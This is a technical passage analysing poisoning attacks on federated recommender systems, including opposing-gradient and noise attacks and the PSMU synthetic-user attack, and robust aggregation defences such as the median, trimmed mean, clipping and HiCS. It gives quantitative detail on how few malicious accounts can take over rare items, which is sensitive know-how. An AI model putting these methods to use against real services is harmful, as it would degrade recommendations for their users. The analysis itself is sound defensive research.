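$$1 - \frac{C}{\beta-1}\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,m\right)^{1-\beta}$$

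If the least popular items have one interaction and β is 2, then *C* is 1 and the share is 1 − 1/*x*\*. With a median, 10 attackers can break 90% of items and 100 attackers can break 99%. With a rule that tolerates only 25% false gradients, 10 attackers could break 97%.

The study uses the Steam dataset as its worked example. If 5% of clients are malicious, 197 attackers join 3,753 honest users, and each game can get up to 197 false gradients. Since 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions, the attackers can control the median for nearly the whole catalogue.

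The few popular items account for a large share of what people choose, so the proportion of recommendations that go wrong need not be 97%. In MovieLens-100K, according to the PIECK paper, the most popular 15% of films have more than half of all interactions. A targeted attacker has an easier task because it only needs to break one rare item.

### The sparse-aggregation attack in experiments

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a matrix factorisation model for 200 epochs and ran the attack from the first epoch. The framework they describe has no client sampling, so every client takes part in every round. In the two full-knowledge versions of the attack, the malicious clients send the opposite of the honest clients' total, divided equally among themselves. In the two noise versions, they all send the same noise.

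Each type of attack is also run with and without a cap on the number of items for which a client may send gradients. Without the cap, a malicious client sends a gradient for all 5,134 Steam games, which a server could easily notice because the average user has 31. The cap is quite generous, since it equals the largest number of interactions any honest client has. The more popular an item is, the more often capped attackers choose it.

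The table shows HR@10 when attackers send opposing gradients and the server applies a median or clips gradient lengths.

| Dataset | Server's rule | Items per attacker | 1% malicious | 3% malicious | 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Median | All | 0.442 | 0.084 | 0.092 |
| MovieLens-1M | Median | Capped | 0.445 | 0.364 | 0.090 |
| MovieLens-1M | Clipping | All | 0.447 | 0.431 | 0.210 |
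| MovieLens-1M | Clipping | Capped | 0.452 | 0.438 | 0.279 |
| Steam | Median | All | 0.232 | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| Steam | Median | Capped | 0.460 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Steam | Clipping | All | 0.132 | 0.129 | 0.130 |
| Steam | Clipping | Capped | 0.267 | 0.132 | 0.136 |

On MovieLens-1M, both rules withstood the attack when 1% of clients were malicious, but the median failed at 5% even with the cap. Steam has far fewer interactions per item, and neither rule protected it at 3%. The cap mainly helped when there were few attackers.

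The median collapsed on MovieLens-1M when 3% of clients were attackers. The breakdown argument suggests it should have done better, since there were only 186 attackers and the average film has 270 interactions. One explanation is that attackers don't need a majority when honest clients disagree. Suppose 60 honest clients send −1 and 40 send +1, so their total is −20. To cancel it, 21 attackers each send about +0.95. In order, the values are now 60 at −1, 21 at +0.95 and 40 at +1, so the median is +0.95 instead of −1. The attackers have reversed the direction of the update with 17% of the gradients. A breakdown point of 0.5 only means that attackers who send less than half the gradients cannot push the median to an arbitrarily extreme value.

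A similar calculation may explain why clipping worked better on MovieLens-1M than on Steam. With 1% malicious clients, 61 attackers on MovieLens-1M have to cancel about 270 honest gradients for an average film, so each false gradient may be up to four times as long as an honest one, and clipping shortens it. On Steam, 37 attackers have to cancel about 22 honest gradients per game, so the false gradients are shorter than honest ones and a limit on each item's gradient would not affect them.

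Random noise also broke the median, so hiding honest gradients from attackers is not enough to protect a recommender. When 5% of clients were malicious and sent noise for every item on MovieLens-1M, HR@10 was 0.089 under the median and 0.433 under clipping. The cap raised the median's result to 0.224, still less than half of the model's HR@10 without an attack. On Steam, the same noise without the cap reduced HR@10 to 0.055 under the median and 0.044 under clipping.

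The attack also worked on a graph model when 10% of clients were malicious, even if those clients poisoned only the item embeddings and not the densely aggregated weights. When the server used a mean, starting the attack later reduced the damage from opposing gradients, because they froze a model that had already learned something. Noise still caused a sharp drop when it started late.

### Gradients for items a client has never used

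The second proposition counts one honest gradient per interaction, but clients also send gradients for the unchosen items they sample. Clients in the study's own experiments do this too, because their loss function compares chosen items with unchosen ones. An unpopular item can therefore get many more honest gradients than it has interactions.

The theoretical argument in the PIECK paper does allow for these extra gradients. Let *a* be the share of malicious clients, and let *h*ⱼ be the probability that an honest client has item *j* in its local data. If all malicious clients attack item *j*, Zhang and colleagues expect the false share of its gradients to be

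$$E_j = \frac{a}{(1-a)\,h_j + a}$$

When every honest client holds the item, *h*ⱼ is 1 and the false share is *a*. As *h*ⱼ falls towards 0, the false share approaches 1. A median needs a false share below 0.5, so *h*ⱼ must be greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

The paper then sets *a* to 0.5, the highest malicious share a median can withstand under dense aggregation. *h*ⱼ would then have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the paper concludes that the median does not work for recommenders. But the calculation only rules out a median when half of all clients are malicious. With 5% malicious clients, *h*ⱼ has to exceed 5.3%, and with 0.1%, only 0.1%.

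The number of honest clients that hold a rare item depends on how many unchosen items each client samples. On MovieLens-1M, with a fifth of the data held out for testing, the average client trains on about 133 chosen films. If it samples four unchosen films for each of these, it draws about 530 of the 3,540 films its user has never chosen, so any given one has a 15% chance of being drawn. About 900 honest clients would therefore hold a film that nobody has chosen, compared with six attackers at a malicious share of 0.1%.

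The next table applies the formula to an item with no interactions. The percentages were calculated for this report from the dataset sizes, not taken from any of the papers. The calculation assumes that every client is average and samples without repeats.

| Dataset | Items sampled per chosen item | Honest clients holding the item | False share, 0.1% malicious | False share, 1% malicious | False share, 5% malicious |
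|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 4 | 15% | 0.7% | 6% | 26% |
| MovieLens-1M | 1 | 3.7% | 3% | 21% | 58% |
| Amazon Digital Music | 4 | 0.28% | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| Amazon Digital Music | 1 | 0.07% | 59% | 94% | 99% |

If clients sample four films for each chosen one, attackers would need to control about 13% of all clients to outnumber the honest gradients for any film on MovieLens-1M. On the Amazon data, 0.3% would be enough. The claim that false gradients overwhelm rare items therefore holds for large, sparse catalogues, but not for MovieLens-1M at the low percentages of malicious clients that many attack papers use.

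The PIECK paper's results also contradict its conclusion about the median. Its defence tests used MovieLens-100K with 5% malicious clients, 256 clients per round and one sampled item per chosen item. By the same arithmetic, a film that nobody has chosen would get about 16 honest gradients and 13 false ones per round. With matrix factorisation, the median cut PIECK's ER@10 from 93.4% to zero.

With the neural model, though, ER@10 stayed at 100% under the median. The dataset, round size and malicious share were the same, so the number of honest gradients cannot explain the difference. The paper suggests that a learnable interaction function is easier to poison.

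Honest gradients from clients that sampled the target item also lower its score, as those from clients 1 and 2 did for item B. Rong, He and Chen (2022) call such clients "hard users" in *Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios*, and design one of the paper's attacks to overcome them.

However, honest gradients can be small even when there are many of them. If a client predicts a probability of 0.02 for an unpopular item, its gradient for that item in matrix factorisation is only 2% as long as its user embedding. One large false gradient can therefore dominate a plain sum. Honest gradients get longer as the item's predicted probability rises, so they may offset the false gradient if the server clips it.

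### Small samples of clients

The false shares above are averages over many rounds, but the server has to decide on an update using only the current round's clients. In *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) select 50 clients per round and make 1% of all users malicious. A round therefore has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one attacker.

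The attacker's influence then depends on how many of the other 49 clients hold the target film. On MovieLens-1M, with a fifth of the data held out and four films sampled for each one chosen, about seven of them would hold the target even if nobody had chosen it. With one film sampled for each one chosen, the average is below two, and there is a 15% chance that no honest client holds the target. In that case, the server receives only the false gradient for that film, and a median returns it unchanged.

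By this arithmetic, which again is not from any paper, attackers would be the only clients to send a gradient for such a film in about 6% of rounds. Yu and colleagues train for up to 6,000 rounds, over which this would happen about 370 times, or about once with four sampled films. On Amazon Digital Music, it would happen in roughly a third of rounds even with four sampled items.

Larger rounds help on MovieLens-1M but not on the Amazon data. With 1,000 clients and one film sampled for each film chosen, about 37 honest clients would hold the targeted film on MovieLens-1M, compared with ten attackers. On the Amazon data, even four sampled items for each item chosen would give fewer than three honest gradients against the same ten. The server could wait until several clients have sent gradients for an item, but it would then train rare items more slowly, and attackers could send enough gradients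 to meet that threshold themselves.

Experiments suggest that such set-up details matter. Yu and colleagues' attack pulls item embeddings into a few tight groups so that many items get similar scores. In their own tests of matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M, it cut HR@5 from 0.0355 to 0.0245 with 1% malicious clients, a fall of 31%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack in the sparse-aggregation study, 3% malicious clients reduced HR@5 only from 0.312 to 0.303. The absolute scores differ because Yu's group ranks the full catalogue. The two studies also use different optimisers and embedding sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling, which may account for only part of the difference.

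An attacker can also exploit how the server weights clients. *UA-FedRec* (2022), an untargeted attack on news recommenders, was effective when only 0.1% of clients were malicious. It works partly by misreporting data quantities to amplify false updates, which honest clients cannot counter just by outnumbering the malicious ones.

The training loss can also change how many clients count towards an item's update. Yu and colleagues add a small penalty on the size of all model parameters, a common way to stop them from growing too large. If a client computes this penalty over the whole item table, it sends a non-zero gradient for every item, including those outside its local data. With their setting of 0.00001, the gradient for an embedding value of 0.5 is only 0.00001. But a server that identifies an item's clients by their non-zero rows would count all 50 clients, and the median for a rare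 film would be close to zero again. That would block most attacks on the film, but training would also change its embedding very little. Clients can avoid this by applying the penalty only to items in their local data, so that a rare film's update depends only on the few clients whose data include it.

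## What a defence costs honest users

A server that discounts unusual gradients sometimes discounts an honest user's, and the model then learns less about what that user likes. The accuracy loss from a defence is the drop this causes when nobody is attacking. Comparing defended and undefended models under attack does not measure this loss, because both models were trained with attackers.

### Comparing four training runs

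A complete test trains the model four times, once for each combination of defence on or off and attack on or off. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) report all four in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, though for an image classifier. (A "Byzantine" client is one that may send anything.) They divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, among 16 clients. In the attacked runs, four of the clients sent random noise.

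Chen and colleagues used a trimmed mean as their defence. For each number in the update, the server drops the four highest and four lowest values and averages the rest. Without the defence, it takes a plain mean. The researchers also varied how much the clients' data differ, from a fairly even mix of classes for every client to most of a client's pictures coming from a few classes.

| Clients' data | No defence, no attack | Defence, no attack | No defence, attack | Defence, attack | Accuracy cost |
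|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 65.6% | 48.5% | 10.0% | 54.6% | 17.1 points |
| Moderately different | 78.8% | 76.8% | 10.1% | 74.2% | 2.0 points |
| Similar | 80.2% | 77.9% | 10.0% | 75.8% | 2.3 points |

The defence raises accuracy under attack from the level of random guessing to 54.6%, even when clients are very different from one another. But when there is no attack, it lowers honest clients' accuracy by 17 points.

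The defended model in the top row was more accurate under attack than without an attack, probably because the trimmed mean discarded a smaller share of the honest values. It always drops eight of the 16 values. Without attackers, all eight dropped values are honest, so the server keeps half of the honest values. When four clients send large random numbers, about four of the dropped values are noise, so the server keeps about two thirds of the honest values.

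Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. When clients are very different, it lowers accuracy by 17.1 points in a run without an attack and raises it by 44.6 points in a run with one, so it breaks even on average if 28% of runs are attacked. When clients are moderately different, the break-even rate is 3%. An operator who fears a useless model more than a slightly worse one would accept the defence at lower attack rates.

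A defence against a weak attack may reduce accuracy more than the attack itself would. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* argues that robust rules are too conservative when malicious clients only train on false labels, and that a plain mean is more robust if clients' data differ. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' sparse-aggregation study, label flipping did not lower the undefended recommender's HR@10, so a defence could only have reduced accuracy.

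### Why some cost is unavoidable

Suppose that, of ten honest clients, nine send 0 and one sends 10. The mean is 1, but the median is 0, so a server that uses the median ignores the client that sent 10.

More training does not remove the effect. Suppose the model has a single parameter that starts at 0. That value fits nine users' data perfectly, but the tenth user's data fit best at −10. If each client's loss is half the squared distance from its best value, the first gradients are nine 0s and one 10. A server that uses the mean gradient moves the parameter to −1, where the gradients sum to zero, while a server that uses the median leaves it at 0 however long training lasts.

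No rule that uses only these ten numbers can solve this problem, because the same numbers could have come from nine honest clients, whose average is 0, and one attacker. A rule that is certain to be right in that case must return 0, so it also returns 0 when all ten clients are honest.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, turn this idea into a definition. Let *n* be the number of clients and *f* the number of malicious ones, with *f* below *n*/2. An aggregation rule *F* is (*f*, κ)-robust if, for any inputs **x**₁ to **x**ₙ and any set *S* of *n* − *f* of them,

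$$\lVert F(\mathbf{x}_1,\ldots,\mathbf{x}_n) - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_S \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_S \rVert^2$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_S$ is the average over *S*. The condition must hold for every such set because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. The sum on the right, divided by |*S*|, is the variance of the honest gradients, so with a κ of 0.25 the rule's output can differ from the honest average by up to half a standard deviation.

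No rule can have a κ below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). The ten-client example leads to a short proof:

1. Let *n* − *f* clients send 0 and *f* clients send 1.
2. If the clients that sent 0 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0.
3. The honest clients could instead be the *f* that sent 1 and *n* − 2*f* of those that sent 0. Their average is then *f*/(*n* − *f*), and their variance is *f*(*n* − 2*f*)/(*n* − *f*)².
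4. The rule still returns 0. Dividing its squared error by the variance gives *f*/(*n* − 2*f*).

In step 3 the attackers send the same value as the majority, which is enough to make the server ignore an honest minority. With ten clients and one attacker, κ is at least 1/8.

This error carries over to the trained model. Allouah and colleagues analyse gradient descent in which every client reports its full gradient every round. After *T* rounds, the gradient of the honest clients' average loss, which would be zero at a perfect solution, satisfies

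$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat{\theta}) \rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)}{T}$$

The constant *L* limits how quickly the gradients can change, and the bracket is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. *G*² bounds the variance of the honest clients' gradients. More training shrinks the last term, but 4κ*G*² remains. Under the same assumptions, every algorithm has a worst-case error of at least order (*f*/*n*)*G*², which disappears only if the honest clients have identical gradients.

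*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) reports that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable even when all honest clients' data come from one distribution. In that setting, honest clients' gradients differ only because their samples are finite, and larger samples bring them closer together. A recommender's users have different tastes, so longer histories won't make their gradients agree.

### Reducing the avoidable part

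Many aggregation rules harm honest users more than necessary. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) reports that the rules of the time failed to converge on heterogeneous data even without attackers. It proposes that the server first average the gradients in small random groups, then aggregate those averages.

Allouah and colleagues propose a different step, nearest neighbour mixing. The server replaces each gradient with the average of the *n* − *f* gradients closest to it, including itself, and then applies its usual aggregation rule. Suppose six clients send 0, four send 10 and *f* is 1. The mean is 4 and the median is 0. After mixing, the six zeros become 3.33 and the four tens become 4.44, so the median is 3.33, much closer to the original mean.

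Mixing helps large minorities but not a single outlier, such as the lone user in the original example, who looks exactly like an attacker. The nine zeros stay at 0, the 10 becomes 1.11, and the median is still 0.

The server could use additional information to tell honest users from attackers. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) claim that their method converges under attack at the same rate as leading methods converge without an attack. The method relies on a vetted dataset at the server, which would be hard to obtain for a recommender.

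### How close common rules come to the limit

Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring gradients instead of selecting one. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. The "optimal" in their subtitle refers to their measure, the smallest κ that a rule satisfies, and they do not show that Multi-Krum is the best possible rule.

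The table gives numerical values for their formulas and for those that Chen and colleagues list for the other rules. The values are for a large number of clients, with Multi-Krum averaging *n* − *f* of them.

| Rule | κ with 1% malicious | κ with 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any rule | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Trimmed mean | at most 0.06 | at most 0.84 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.04 to 1.33 | 0.50 to 2.62 |
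| Krum | 1.02 to 5.9 | 1.25 to 6.6 |
| Median | at most 4.1 | at most 5.1 |

The lower figures for Multi-Krum are four times the minimum. Bareilles and colleagues prove this for *n* above 3*f* with a simple arrangement of inputs. For example, with ten clients and *f* = 1, suppose one client sends −1, eight send 0 and one sends 0.99. Multi-Krum drops the −1 because it is slightly further from the zeros, and averages the rest to 0.11. If the client that sent 0.99 was the attacker, the honest average is −0.11. Because Multi-Krum excluded an honest user and kept the attacker, its error is about twice what it would have been if it had returned 0, and its squared error is about four times as large.

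These are worst cases over all possible inputs, and they assume that the server knows *f*. They do not indicate average accuracy. For instance, if honest gradients are spread evenly around their mean, using the median reduces accuracy very little.

### Misjudging the number of attackers

In practice the true number of malicious clients, *f*, is unknown, so the server prepares for a guessed number, *f̂*.

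Yang, Shi and Li (2025) prove in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that the more attackers a rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when there are none (*f* = 0). According to Chen and colleagues, this bound on κ is *f̂*/(*n* − *f̂*) for clients that take one gradient step per round. The ten-client example with *f̂* = 1 reaches the bound exactly, because the median's squared error is 1 and the variance is 9, a ratio of 1/9.

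Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to any number of attackers below half. If the server overestimates or guesses correctly, κ is at least

$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n - f - \hat{f}}$$

and a rule exists that comes within a constant factor of this. The convergence results assume that all clients report every round, that their losses are smooth and that their disagreement is bounded. If the server underestimates, the error can be unlimited. That is a statement about some rules and not all of them. A trimmed mean fails because it leaves extreme values in, while a median has no such setting to get wrong.

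Their experiments show both kinds of mistake. In this table, *f̂* is the number of values the trimmed mean drops at each end.

| *f̂* | No attackers, very different clients | No attackers, similar clients | Four attackers, very different clients | Four attackers, similar clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
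| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

A defence set up for three attackers left the model almost useless when there were four. With the defence set up for seven, the model lost less than two points when clients were similar and about eleven when they were very different. Overestimating the number of attackers is therefore safer, but it does more harm when clients differ, as a recommender's users do.

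Because clients are sampled at random, some rounds contain more attackers than average, which pushes the server towards overestimating their number. In Yu and colleagues' set-up, with 50 clients per round and 1% of users malicious, a round contains 0.5 attackers on average. If the server prepares for one, it will face two or more in 9% of rounds. To face more than it prepared for less than once in 6,000 rounds on average, it has to prepare for four, or 8% of the clients in each round. Honest users are then subject to a defence set for eight times the average number of attackers.

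Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, propose a rule that they say stays robust even if the server always assumes about half of the clients are malicious. The rule starts from an estimate of the average and ignores gradients beyond a cut-off distance from it, so it can still exclude honest users. In the ten-client example, starting from the true mean of 1, their formula gives a cut-off of 9 if the server assumes 10% of clients are malicious, which just includes the tenth user. If the server assumes 50%, the cut-off is 3 and the tenth user is excluded.

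### Why item tables don't fit the theory

These theorems assume that every client has a gradient for every parameter. Sparse aggregation breaks this assumption, and the server can treat the missing gradients in two ways.

If the server counts missing gradients as zeros, the gradients from clients that hold an item become the outliers. Suppose 1,000 clients take part in a round and the server uses a trimmed mean set to tolerate ten attackers. On Amazon Digital Music, with four sampled items for each chosen one, only about four clients hold the average product. The server drops the ten highest and ten lowest values in each coordinate of the product's gradient, which removes all four clients' contributions, so the product's embedding does not change. On MovieLens-1M, about 179 clients hold the average film, and trimming removes at most 20 of their values in each coordinate.

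If the server leaves the zeros out, *n* becomes the number of clients that sent a gradient for the item. This number varies between items and rounds, so a single *f̂* cannot suit the whole table. Preparing for one attacker among 1,000 clients gives a minimum error of about 0.03 standard deviations when nobody attacks, but preparing for one among five gives 0.5. Attackers may also be the majority of the clients that send gradients for a rare item, which violates the condition that *f* is below *n*/2.

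The convergence proofs also assume that each client's loss is a fixed function of the shared parameters. In a recommender, the loss depends on the user embedding too, which the device changes during training. The lower bound on κ still holds for any set of gradients, but the guarantees about the final model do not directly apply.

### Which users and items lose

An accuracy cost can fall entirely on a few people. The numbers below are invented to show how an average can hide this.

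| Users | Number | HR@10 without defence | HR@10 with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream tastes | 900 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Unusual tastes | 100 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

By the average, this defence costs nothing, although users with unusual tastes have lost more than half of their successful recommendations.

The way recommenders train makes such a pattern plausible. Suppose ten clients train on a film that one client's user chose and the other nine clients sampled as an unchosen item. For simplicity, let every user embedding be 1 and every predicted probability be 0.1. The client whose user chose the film sends a gradient of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and the others each send 0.1. The gradients sum to zero, so an undefended server leaves the film's embedding unchanged, and the prediction matches the share of these users who chose the film. The median gradient is 0.1, so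 a server that uses the median lowers the film's score every round.

If seven of the ten users had chosen the film, the median would raise its score every round instead. In this simple model, the median therefore exaggerates differences in popularity. When clients sample four unchosen items for each chosen one, only one in five of the clients holding an average item has a user who chose it, so most items' scores would fall.

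Real embeddings point in different directions, which weakens the effect. In the sparse-aggregation study, the median with 1% malicious clients came within about 0.02 of the clean model's HR@10 on MovieLens-1M, so it probably reduced average accuracy only slightly. But popular items have most of the interactions and so make up most of the hidden test items, which makes the average a poor measure of accuracy for rare films or the people who like them.

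None of the accuracy figures above is broken down by user taste or item popularity. Without training more models, an experimenter could group users by how popular their chosen items are and compare each group's HR@K with the defence on and off. The same comparison for held-out items grouped by popularity would show whether rare items disappear from the recommendation lists.

### When a loss counts as negligible

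Yuan and colleagues don't say how small a side effect must be to count as negligible, so readers must decide how much loss is acceptable. For a service with ten million users, a drop of 0.01 in HR@K means 100,000 fewer people see the item they would have chosen.

A drop of 0.01 in HR@10 is hard to detect on the usual datasets. With the 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M and an HR@10 of about 0.46, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 0.018 between two equally good models, at the 95% level. With the 943 users of MovieLens-100K, the figure is about 0.044. These estimates treat the two sets of results as independent, and a user-by-user comparison can detect smaller differences. Even so, a difference of 0.01 between a single pair of runs is weak evidence that a defence does or does not reduce accuracy.

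The choice of test can also hide a loss. Suppose a defence on MovieLens-1M pushes a user's held-out film from rank 5 to rank 200 among the 3,540 films the user has not touched. Ranking the full catalogue changes HR@10 from a hit to a miss. But if the film is ranked against 100 random ones, only five or six of those would normally score higher, and the film still makes the top ten about 94% of the time. The top ten of such a sample corresponds to roughly the top 350 of the full catalogue, so the sampled test barely detects damage near the top of the list, where users look.

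A 0.01 loss in accuracy in one paper may not be the same size as a 0.01 loss in another, because papers use different candidate items and hold out different amounts of data. They also use different cutoffs, and HR@20 is easier to score well on than HR@5. Dividing the loss by the undefended score helps a little, but it does not correct for different candidate items. A reliable comparison requires running the defences on the same data with the same test.

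Some defences raise accuracy when nobody is attacking. A recommender trained for a long time on few interactions starts to memorise them, and its predictions for new items get worse. A rule that limits large or unusual gradients can slow this, much as a penalty on the size of the parameters does. A stronger penalty or fewer rounds of training might have improved the undefended model just as much, so a fair test tunes those settings separately for each model. The gain may also go to the majority of users, while the rule holds back gradients from the users whose tastes the model has learned least about.

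## Limiting the size of updates: clipping and the HiCS defence

In the example with items A and B, the attacker won because client 3 could send a gradient many times longer than an honest one. Norm clipping prevents this. The server sets a maximum length ρ for each client's upload and scales down anything longer.

### The clipping formula and its bound

For client *i*, the server makes this replacement before it adds up the gradients:

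$$\nabla V^{(i)} \leftarrow \nabla V^{(i)} \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\rho}{\lVert \nabla V^{(i)} \rVert}\right)$$

The length is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the upload, so one limit applies to all of its rows together. Client 3's gradient of (−3, −3) has a length of 4.24. If ρ is 1, the server shrinks it to (−0.71, −0.71), and B's embedding rises only from −1.1 to about −0.64 in each coordinate. Client 1's two rows together have a length of 0.35, so the server does not change them.

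A sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. If *M* is the set of malicious clients in a round, their total contribution therefore satisfies

$$\left\lVert \sum_{i \in M} \nabla V^{(i)} \right\rVert \le \rho\,|M|$$

The total reaches this bound when all the malicious clients send updates of the maximum length in the same direction. With ρ = 1 on MovieLens-1M, and all the malicious clients taking part, the bound per round is 6 if 0.1% of clients are malicious, 60 if 1% are and 604 if 10% are.

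The bound grows in proportion to the number of accounts, which cost a few cents each. Yuan and colleagues conclude that clipping alone cannot contain an attacker who keeps adding accounts. The server cannot compensate by making ρ very small, because the model would fail to converge.

### Spending the whole allowance on one item

As with RoFL's limit, an attacker can spend the whole allowance on one item, while an honest client spreads it over every item in its local data. With a fifth of the data held out and four films sampled for each one chosen, the average MovieLens-1M client trains on about 664 films. If its 664 rows are equally long and together reach the limit, each has a length of

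$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{664}} \approx 0.039\,\rho$$

An honest row therefore gets about 4% of the allowance (our own calculation from the dataset's averages, not a figure from the papers). A malicious client that uploads only the target's row has as much influence on that film as 26 honest clients pushing in the same direction.

The gap can widen during training. In matrix factorisation, the length of an honest row is the prediction error times the length of the user embedding. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and all errors start at 0.5. The 664 rows have a total length of 12.9, and the server cuts each row to 0.039. If the errors later fall to 0.02, the total is 0.52, so the server doesn't clip the upload and each row has a length of 0.02. A malicious client can still send a row of length 1, which now counts as much as 50 honest ones.

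Clipping also gives active users less influence on each item. If each client's whole update is limited to an L2 norm of 1, a client with 100 rows of equal size can give each row a norm of at most 0.10, while a client with 2,500 such rows can give each at most 0.02.

A separate limit for each row would remove the attacker's advantage and is easy to apply when the server can read the gradients. But it does not help when attackers outnumber honest clients, as they did for most games on Steam in the sparse-aggregation study by Zhang and colleagues.

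### The PSMU attack

Yuan and colleagues published HiCS together with PSMU (poisoning with synthetic malicious users), the attack they mainly tested it against. An attacker who wants an item to outrank what users already see would ideally know their embeddings, but these never leave the users' devices, so PSMU uses synthetic users instead. Each malicious client invents a random history of 30 items, learns a user embedding that fits it, and computes gradients that would raise the target item above that synthetic user's top recommendations and above similar items that could replace it. The client invents a new history each time it takes part, so a few accounts can simulate many users.

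This works because recommenders favour popular items, so imaginary and real users get similar lists. Yuan and colleagues compared the ten most popular items in each group's recommendations by dividing the number of items on both lists by the number on either. Nine of the ten items matched on MovieLens-1M, a score of 0.82, and all ten matched on Amazon Digital Music, a score of 1.0.

PSMU is a hard test for clipping because its item gradients are zero except in the target's row. It also needs very few malicious clients. On MovieLens-1M, three were enough to reach every user of the neural model Fed-NCF, and two were enough for the graph model Fed-LightGCN. On the Amazon data, the attack needed 12 for Fed-NCF and 4 for Fed-LightGCN. A-hum, an earlier attack by Rong and colleagues that also needs no prior knowledge, reached an ER@5 of only about 0.23 against Fed-NCF on MovieLens-1M with six malicious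 clients.

### HiCS step by step

HiCS, short for hierarchical gradient clipping with sparsified updating, adds a memory and another limit to ordinary clipping. The server keeps a memory bank **W**, a table with one row per item that starts at zero. In each round, it does the following:

1. It clips each client's upload to a length of ρ = 1. This is called the client clip below.
2. It adds all the clipped uploads to **W**.
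3. It selects the longest 10% of the rows in **W**, which is 370 rows on MovieLens-1M.
4. It takes these rows out of the bank and resets them to zero there. The other rows stay in the bank and keep accumulating.
5. It computes the average length of the released rows and shortens any longer row to that average. This is called the row clip below.
6. It updates the item table with the released rows. All other items keep their current embeddings.

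If *R* is the set of released items and **w**ⱼ is the row for item *j*, the row clip is

$$\mathbf{w}_j \leftarrow \mathbf{w}_j \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{a}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_j \rVert}\right), \qquad a = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k \in R}\lVert \mathbf{w}_k \rVert$$

### A worked example

Suppose 1% of the clients on MovieLens-1M are malicious, and all 60 of them send a row of length 1 for the same film, in the same direction. No honest client has the film in its local data. The film's row in the bank then has a length of 60. Suppose the server releases it along with 369 honest rows of length 1. The average length is

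$$a = \frac{369 \times 1 + 60}{370} \approx 1.16$$

The server cuts the target's row from 60 to 1.16 and leaves the honest rows unchanged. It permanently discards the remaining 58.84, because it has already reset that row in the bank. With 604 malicious clients, the limit would be 2.63, so ten times as many attackers would have only 2.3 times as much influence.

The row clip depends on the client clip, which limits the size of each upload. Without it, a single attacker could send a row of length 10,000, which would raise the average to 28 and let the target move 28 times as far as an untargeted film. With the client clip, 60 attackers can add at most 60 to the total length, however they divide it between films.

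Neither clip changes the direction of a row. The target's row of length 1.16 still points where the attackers pushed it, so each release moves the film a little further their way. (Some defences therefore combine clipping with a check on the content of updates, such as UNION.)

Honest clients can reverse the direction only by outweighing the attackers in the bank. On MovieLens-1M, about 900 honest clients would hold an unpopular film because they had sampled it. If each pushed directly against the attackers with a row of length 0.039, they would contribute 35 in total. That would outweigh six attackers but not 60. With 60, the attackers would have 25 left over, which would still raise the film's score after the row clip.

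The limit also loosens relative to honest gradients as they shorten. Suppose that late in training the 369 honest rows each have length 0.1. Sixty attackers can then raise the average to 0.26, which lets the target move 2.6 times as far as an honest film. With 604 attackers, it could move 17 times as far. Using the median length of the released rows instead of the mean would keep the limit at 0.1 in both cases.

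### What the memory bank adds

Yuan and colleagues give two reasons for holding gradients back. It delays the attack, because a small group of attackers cannot immediately make the target's row long enough to be released. It also gives honest clients more chances to dilute the false gradients in the row while it is held back.

The dilution argument does not hold if honest and false gradients arrive at a steady rate. Suppose attackers add 6 to the target's row each round, honest clients subtract 2, and the server releases rows once they reach 20. The row reaches 20 after five rounds, with 30 from attackers and −10 from honest clients, the same three-to-one ratio as after the first round. The film's embedding also hasn't changed during those rounds, so honest clients have had no higher score to counteract.

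Waiting helps more when the server samples few clients per round. With 50 clients on MovieLens-1M and one film sampled for each film chosen, some rounds contain an attacker but no honest client that holds the target. An ordinary server would apply the false gradient immediately. If the server keeps the target's row in the bank for ten rounds, it also collects gradients from about 18 honest clients, so one such round has less effect.

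The bank also makes the row clip stricter. In the five-round example, five rounds of uploads give the attackers only one step of average length. Without the row clip, the server would apply the accumulated length of 20 at once, so the bank would only delay the attack.

### Results against PSMU

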